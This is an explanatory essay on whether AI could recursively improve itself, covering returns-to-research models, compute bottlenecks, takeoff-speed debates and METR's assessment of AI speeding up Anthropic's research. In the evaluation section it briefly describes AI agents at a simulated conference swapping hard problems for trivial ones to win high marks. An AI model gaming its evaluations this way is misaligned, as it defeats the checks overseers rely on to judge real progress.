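I. J. Good imagined machines redesigning machines. Genewein and colleagues point out that human abilities also grew in two other ways, through culture and cooperation, and they divide recursive improvement into three corresponding kinds.

The kind closest to Good's works through *better designs*, which they compare to genetic evolution. An AI writes a better training algorithm or lays out a better chip, and the next AI uses it. Genes change slowly, but an AI could rewrite its own design at any time, so they suspect that this kind may matter far more for AI than it did for people. Software already searches for better network designs and tunes training settings. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has also used language models to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network.

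*Better data* corresponds to culture. An AI spends a long time on a proof, a tool or a set of worked answers, and later AIs can use the result without repeating the effort. Developers can also train the next model on it, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. This loop needs no change in design, and Genewein and colleagues think it has plausibly begun.

With *better division of labour*, agents specialise, so the group needs fewer resources to do the same work and can use what it saves to run more agents and specialise further. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with every physics book in his house. This differs from just adding agents to a team because the gains are used for further growth. It is also the kind with the least evidence, since agents today are mostly copies of one general model with different instructions, and they save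 time more by working in parallel than by specialising.

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend partly on which kind of improvement dominates. A new training algorithm may require a new training run, which can take months, whereas an agent can read a useful note written a minute earlier.

### A simple model

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AIs did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. They start with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

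Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The outcome depends on whether the work per doubling grows faster than the workforce.

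One number captures this. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of doublings of software efficiency gained from each doubling of cumulative research effort. Write *S* for the level of software and *R* for all the research done so far. Then:

- *S* grows in proportion to *R* to the power *r*, so doubling *S* means multiplying *R* by 2^(1/*r*).
- Since *R* grows by that factor at every doubling, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before.
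- With compute fixed, the amount of research the AIs do in a month is proportional to *S*, so after each doubling they work twice as fast.

Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last but proceeds twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long. If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings get shorter, whereas they get longer if *r* is below 1.

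The table assumes, for round numbers, that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings are about a thousandfold improvement.

| *r* | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.4 | 12, 9.8, 8.1 | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22 | 53 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | 1,023 years |

For *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings would take a finite time, 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Taken literally, it means software would become infinitely good within those 41 months.

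No real process reaches the infinite point. The 21st doubling would have to take less than nine hours, which is too little time to train a large model or even run many experiments. A fixed set of chips can also do only so much useful work per second, however good its software. As software approaches that limit, further research achieves less and less, and *r* falls to zero. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to bend into an S-shape well before the infinite point, though nobody knows where it would start to bend.

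Values of *r* just above and just below 1, the threshold between an "explosion" and a "fizzle", produce similar curves for years, and the curves separate completely only in the long run. A thousandfold improvement takes 7.7 years with *r* = 1.1 and 14.5 years with *r* = 0.9. The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r* for dating superintelligence, because halving it halves every other time in the table.

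Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025. They guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two, because the computers that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and perhaps many millions within a few years. That workforce might achieve much less than its size suggests. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Researchers working at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace.

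If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson compare that with AI's current yearly progress from all sources, including new chips. So the first year could be very eventful even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimates of r

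*r* can be estimated before automated researchers exist, since human research on software should show the same diminishing returns. The rough method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson take most of their figures from Epoch AI, which estimated research effort in computer vision by counting the people who had published on the subject.

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
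|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |

The figure for algorithms in general is a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by 7 per cent growth in programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson warn readers not to trust it much. Computer vision is the most relevant field in the table, and they mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch in which language models did at least as well.

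Measures of training efficiency leave out improvements that developers make after training, such as better tools and instructions, and new abilities that no older model had. Eth and Davidson think correcting for each omission could double *r*, which raises their estimate to between 1 and 4. But all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing, so they cut the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

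That range spans the whole of the first table, from a thousandfold improvement in just over three years to one that takes a thousand years, so it can't support a confident forecast either way. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and says that the measures of both research effort and progress are very poor. Counting authors, for instance, gives a brilliant researcher the same weight as a student named on one paper.

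A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), also accounts for how far software is from its limits and how large the initial speed-up would be. It gives a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, three years of progress are about ten doublings and ten years are about 33. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect a burst that probably ends after a limited number of doublings, and they think software is unlikely to go straight from human level to its physical limits. Their paper does not independently confirm the earlier one, because both rely heavily on the same Epoch estimates.

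Davidson and colleagues published another growth model in 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite it for the economic conditions under which automating AI research would cause explosive growth. A better model can show which quantities matter, but it can't replace thirty years of data that nobody collected.

### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given good enough reasons to accept them. Accelerating growth that lasts for many doublings is rare, so he thinks predicting it requires unusually strong evidence, and that the existing evidence falls far short. He also argues that in most fields researchers find the easy ideas first, and further progress becomes harder.

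His best-known example is the computer chip. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and other economists that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace of Moore's law, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

This is strong evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that *r* is below 1. Over roughly forty years, research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the transistor count doubled about twenty times. That gives an *r* of about 5, in line with Eth and Davidson's figure for graphics chips. Ideas about chips got much harder to find, but chips still improved far faster than the number of researchers grew. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated.

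So diminishing returns alone don't refute the argument for an explosion, because the argument already includes them. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or about thirteen times. Assuming that *r* will hold for another ten doublings is bold but perhaps reasonable, while assuming that it will hold for 33 is much harder to defend.

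Genewein and colleagues are less worried about ideas getting harder to find. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes decades, but a company that already has capable AI researchers could run 18 times as many of them within weeks, or within hours if it took chips away from other work. This would produce a large acceleration, but not a continuing one, because the company can only reassign its chips once. After that, adding more researchers would require new chips or better software.

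AIs must be able to do every part of the research before the software adds to the workforce in the way the simple model assumes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software: cheaper AI labour and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. Cheaper labour helps little when a few human-only tasks hold up everything else. A laboratory could still be waiting for the same three people to choose its experiments after AIs became a thousand times cheaper, while a modest gain in ability that let AIs choose well might speed up the whole laboratory.

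### Whether cleverness can replace compute

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. In a software-only explosion, the number of researchers might grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. Whether those researchers could make progress a thousand times as fast depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting.

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily producers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. A bakery with one oven gains little from hiring a hundred bakers, so its σ is near zero. A farmer who can harvest with either workers or machines has a high σ.

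Suppose thinking and compute start out equally important, and the amount of thinking then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. Under the standard formula that economists use, research speeds up about thirtyfold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and not quite twofold if σ is 0.5. If σ is close to zero, research hardly speeds up at all. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on what thinking can achieve with a given number of chips. At 0.5, the speed of research could never more than double, however many AIs joined in.

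In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using data on research compute and wages. With their basic model, they found that compute and thinking replace each other easily, which would allow an explosion. When they changed one assumption to account for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, their estimate of σ was close to zero.

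The two results differ so much because they count experiments differently. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from a model the size of GPT-3, each doubling of efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments on the same chips, which eases the shortage of compute. But if they need to test ideas on models as large as the best ones, the experiments grow as fast as the capacity to run them. A company with ten times the chips then can't run any more experiments than before, because each one is ten times larger.

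Eth and Davidson think researchers could often manage with small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, and work on things that need little compute, such as the instructions and tools given to finished models. Eth and Davidson admit these workarounds would slow progress, which is partly why they lowered *r*.

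The best evidence on the other side is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. An AI that tested both designs only in small models might have missed most of that advantage. Eth and Davidson raise a related worry. Each time computing power grew, researchers could pick the easy ideas that work only at the new scale, but with a fixed supply of chips there would be no new scale to explore.

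*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers shortages of compute for running the AI researchers and training the next model, as well as for experiments. If a company moves chips from experiments to running AI researchers, it has more ideas but less compute to test them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves shortages of experimental and training compute out of its model, so a result favouring an explosion doesn't settle whether one can happen with a fixed supply of chips.

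Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. If each generation takes two months to train and doubles the quality of the software, there can be at most six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, in a year. That is very fast growth, but the doublings no longer come faster and faster. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, a company could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one.

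This dispute looks more important than the one about whether ideas get harder to find. If half of the past improvement in computer vision was due to growth in compute, an *r* of 1.4 drops to 0.7, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. A company could help settle the dispute by giving similar teams different amounts of compute for several months and comparing what they discover. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials for this purpose.

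### Judging work above human level

An AI that improves itself step by step needs a way to measure whether each change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem* and regard it as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. Developers already struggle to write new tests as fast as models master the old ones. Once AI surpasses human level, people can no longer check an answer against their own best attempt, or at least not quickly enough for a loop that runs continuously.

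Bad tests are harmful here because the loop optimises whatever they measure. If a bug gives high marks for nonsense, a strong enough search will find it, and the next generation will be better at exploiting it. The agents at the simulated mathematics conference did this when they swapped hard problems for trivial ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated, since any test of general ability has many parts and so many places for errors.

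Researchers have discussed two ways to test whether self-improving AIs are getting better. AIs could generate the tests, for instance by competing against one another or by setting problems for other AIs to solve. Or developers could judge AIs by their success at something open-ended, such as scientific discovery. A discovery is hard to fake, but it may take years, so the AIs would get very little feedback. Relying on mathematical proof doesn't solve the problem either. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine" that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such a machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and it would miss many beneficial changes because it couldn't find a proof for them.

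The evaluation problem affects some improvements more than others. If a new method reaches the same loss on the same text with half the compute, it doesn't take a superhuman judge to see that it is better. Such efficiency gains could continue for a long time. It is much harder to tell whether a new model gives wiser advice about a war or a merger. The evaluation problem therefore seems more likely to make an explosion uneven than to stop the growth in software efficiency. The fastest gains would be in mathematics, programming and AI research itself.

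### Chips and laboratories

The simple model holds the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, and AIs would help design better ones. Eth and Davidson therefore consider an explosion more likely than their fixed-chip analysis suggests. Past returns to chip research were also higher than most estimates of returns to software research.

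The supply of chips responds slowly, though. An AI might finish a design in an afternoon, but a factory still takes years to build and a wafer takes months to pass through it. Robots and better planning could shorten these times, but only up to a point. Genewein and colleagues expect these slow physical steps to dampen any feedback loop that includes hardware. If software progress stalls until more chips arrive, the takeoff could last years even if every AI thinks a hundred times faster than a person.

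The need for physical experiments also limits what an explosion in software could produce. An AI doing AI research can test most of its ideas on a computer, but a new drug has to be tested in people, and a superintelligence in the strict sense has to excel at medicine too. Better reasoning would reduce the number of experiments needed, perhaps by a lot, but an AI could still plausibly take over AI research years before it met the strict definition.

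### How abrupt it would be

Much of the present disagreement about takeoff goes back to a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Both thought AI could transform the world very quickly, but they disagreed about whether one project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that learned to improve its own design might go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours, a process he called "FOOM". He pointed to human evolution as a precedent. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the genetic differences are small, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He thought a few important insights might open a similar gap between one AI and its rivals. Unlike evolution, the AI could then apply its new intelligence to its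 own design.

Because the world economy had sped up abruptly at least twice, with farming and then with industry, Hanson expected another such change, after which output might double every few weeks or months. But he thought the growth would be spread across a large part of the economy, because useful knowledge consists mostly of a huge number of small improvements, which people copy, sell and steal. A team working alone would be like a town trying to outgrow the rest of the world, and it would do better by trading.

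The development of language models has provided some evidence for both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. Companies have needed enormous amounts of data and thousands of times more compute than before, and rivals have usually caught up with a new model within months, as Hanson would have expected. Yet the same basic design learned to write, program and prove theorems, which fits better with Yudkowsky's belief in a few general insights than with a long list of separate tools. The evidence so far is weak for either side, because they disagree mainly about what happens after AIs take over AI research. Yudkowsky has since put less emphasis on a sudden takeoff, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares leaves it out of the main argument.

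In 2018 Christiano restated the question of takeoff speed in a form that people could check. He called takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff in this sense could still transform the world within a decade, but the years of visible growth beforehand would give people warning.

The simple model shows why a smooth process might give little warning of this kind. The software improves by one doubling after another, with no sudden leap or secret insight. But if *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, the software becomes a thousand times better in just over three months. Economic statistics for those months would probably come out after the software had already improved that much.

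## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Eth and Davidson's model begins once AIs do all the research on AI software. No company had reached that point by late 2026, but staff at the leading companies were using AI for much of their daily work. The most detailed study of how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase.

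### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and the company's spending on running its own AI agents. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

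The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, it combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes by hugobowne, says that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

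An analyst can detect a change of pace by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With the break in October 2025, METR got a ratio of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast after the break as before it.

A doubled slope doesn't mean the models are twice as good. The later line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), so the earlier line must have risen by about 15. Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise on Epoch's index corresponds to a doubling in the length of task that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. If the rule also held for Anthropic's index, task length would grow eightfold in a year at the old pace and more than fiftyfold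 at the new one.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other choices, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR is less certain than the regression interval implies, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The German reprint of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that most of the staff on the project accept "about twice", but that they still disagree among themselves.

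The result also depends on models the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models, had given lower estimates: at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

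Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced its Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. On this reading, progress still got faster, though by less than METR's central estimate. Two of the unreleased models also share their dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests.

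### From a slope to a cause

METR reasons largely by elimination. Improvements normally get harder to find and depend on growing compute, so METR thought that a marked acceleration would need a large increase in some other input. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the number of human researchers kept growing at about its old rate. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. The amount of work done by AI clearly did grow, and METR found the interviews and staff surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace.

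METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the present acceleration, but calls the number very uncertain. If the 80 per cent applies to the extra pace, AI alone raised progress to about 1.8 times its old rate. Over METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup, the figure for AI alone would be between about 1.2 and 2.6.

The timing makes it harder to tell how much of the faster pace is due to AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when the slope changed in late 2025, but that AI's share then grew until it explained most of the faster pace by October 2026. The same straight line on the chart therefore has different explanations at different times. METR may have good evidence for this, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

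The blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The faster progress of the best models since 2024 came at first from OpenAI's models, and the rate of progress of Anthropic's models did not also roughly double until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was just late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning. The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers together fits this suggestion, since OpenAI had already sped up.

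METR partly allows for this by listing an unusually slow start at Anthropic among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. A late switch to reinforcement learning should raise the slope once, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, whereas help from ever better AIs should keep raising it. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would favour the second explanation, but the public chart has too few models since the break to show which is right.

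Industry-wide figures can also be distorted when the leading company changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth could speed up just because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

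Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which is confident only that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The extra money could have gone to experiments, staff and training data. But Imas and Garicano's result makes the 80 per cent harder to accept on trust.

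### Twelvefold productivity and twofold progress

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as the company's overall gain.

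Earlier surveys at Anthropic drew similar criticism. When one produced a fourfold productivity estimate, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026), in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, objected to another survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

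Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, research wouldn't necessarily progress twelve times as fast. If coding takes a third of a project's time and AI speeds up only the coding, then coding twelve times as fast finishes the project only 1.4 times as fast. Cotra works in the other direction and asks how much faster researchers must be working if the pace of progress has doubled.

Progress comes from chips as well as methods. In Genewein and colleagues' figures, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, which is 3.75-fold from hardware multiplied by threefold from algorithms. If progress went twice as fast, effective compute would grow as much in one year as it now does in two, or about 127-fold. If hardware still contributed only 3.75-fold, algorithms would have to contribute about 34-fold, which is 3.2 years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to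 3 times the old pace, and she uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally and uses a standard formula in which the speed of research grows with the square root of labour. Doing research two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary gain in labour is about tenfold, though it could be much more or less.

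She compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world. This is more useful than hiring nine colleagues for each researcher, because ten people get less done in one day than one person does in ten days.

The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold one that staff reported, but this is weak confirmation because nobody has measured the quantities Cotra assumes. If her reading of METR is right, though, thinking may replace compute more easily than Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result suggests. A two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms would be hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.5 or less, unless Anthropic also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments.

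Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, estimated the speedup from the amount of code produced. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa calculated that under several standard economic models, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. AI-written code may well be longer than necessary, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

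### Bottlenecks and autonomous work

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It saw no sign of a significant limit in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The 12 months also end before 2028, when the leading companies' share of the world's chips would stop them growing at their present rate.

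Nearly all of the speed-up so far comes from people using AI as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

METR's figures apply to well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to messier work, and Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. The figures could also understate progress, since METR has seen cases in which AECI rose more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Later in November, METR published results for public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful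 for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR says that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

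Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the full text of a more detailed explanation by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

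Outsiders can therefore argue about the slope, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did, but they can't check the attribution to AI or the search for bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it.

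That makes METR's independence important. It reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that the result is wrong, but it is one group's opinion of evidence that the company controls. Naam used almost no Anthropic data in his own analysis for this reason, and he calls the secrecy irresponsible.

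Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why outside access was still worth having. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

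The factor of two matters because it appears in Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. She reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold in the filing for its stock-market listing, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

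Whether Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress depends on the baseline. METR compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was slow in that period, its fastest earlier rate was higher, and its current rate might be less than double that.

### How the companies measure automation

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution.

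The index rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but it measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, AI must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead, which agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

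OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. OpenAI, like Anthropic, made the measurements itself. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

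### Short tasks and rejected papers

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its agents perform in daily use, and Naam uses those figures to criticise the benchmark charts. He finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous correction for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores give about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. Between June and October, the task length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than those estimates predicted.

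Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. The remaining gap of at least threefold probably reflects the messiness of real work.

Naam's data are compatible with a large speed-up, because an assistant can be useful while failing often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI succeeds at half of its two-hour tasks and that checking each result takes ten minutes. The researcher spends ten minutes on every task and another two hours on each one the AI failed, for an average of 70 minutes instead of 120. The work then goes about 1.7 times as fast, even though the AI is far from 80 per cent reliable on tasks of that length. METR's findings therefore don't contradict Naam's point if it is about how long AIs can work reliably alone. His figures come from OpenAI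 and Google, and Anthropic's internal models may do better.

Kirgis and colleagues tested autonomy more directly in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two questions are a tiny sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Still, METR's November findings don't show that agents can now produce research that experts would accept.

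The November report's figures are higher than some people had expected. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's low figure of 1.3 is at the top of Greenblatt's range.

The report's implications are less clear for Cunningham and colleagues, who argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were too weak to sustain themselves. AI can double the pace of research even if the returns to research, *r*, are too low for an explosion. METR's evidence covers one year at one company, with people still leading most of the work and the supply of chips still growing. If the help from AI keeps increasing as fast as staff report and Anthropic's slope stays at twice its old value, Cunningham and colleagues will look right. If the slope rises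 to three or four times its old value without faster growth in compute, that would be strong evidence against them.

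## How forecasters turn trends into dates

METR found that Anthropic makes progress about twice as fast as before. To turn that speed into a date, a forecaster also has to decide how much further AI must go. Some measure that distance in computation, some in the length of tasks an AI can do, and others in years of research. Most accept the same data about the recent past, yet their dates for AI that matches people at mental work range from 2027 to the 2040s.

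### Computation compared with the brain

In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, known as *biological anchors*, uses brains and evolution to estimate how much computation the training would take. She then projected how much computation a developer could buy each year and looked for the year when that would be enough.

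A brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain has done about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹ in total. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two, for training a neural network that is about as powerful as a brain but learns as slowly as artificial networks do. Those estimates also vary enormously, because training takes far less computation when feedback on the network's performance comes within seconds than when it takes months.

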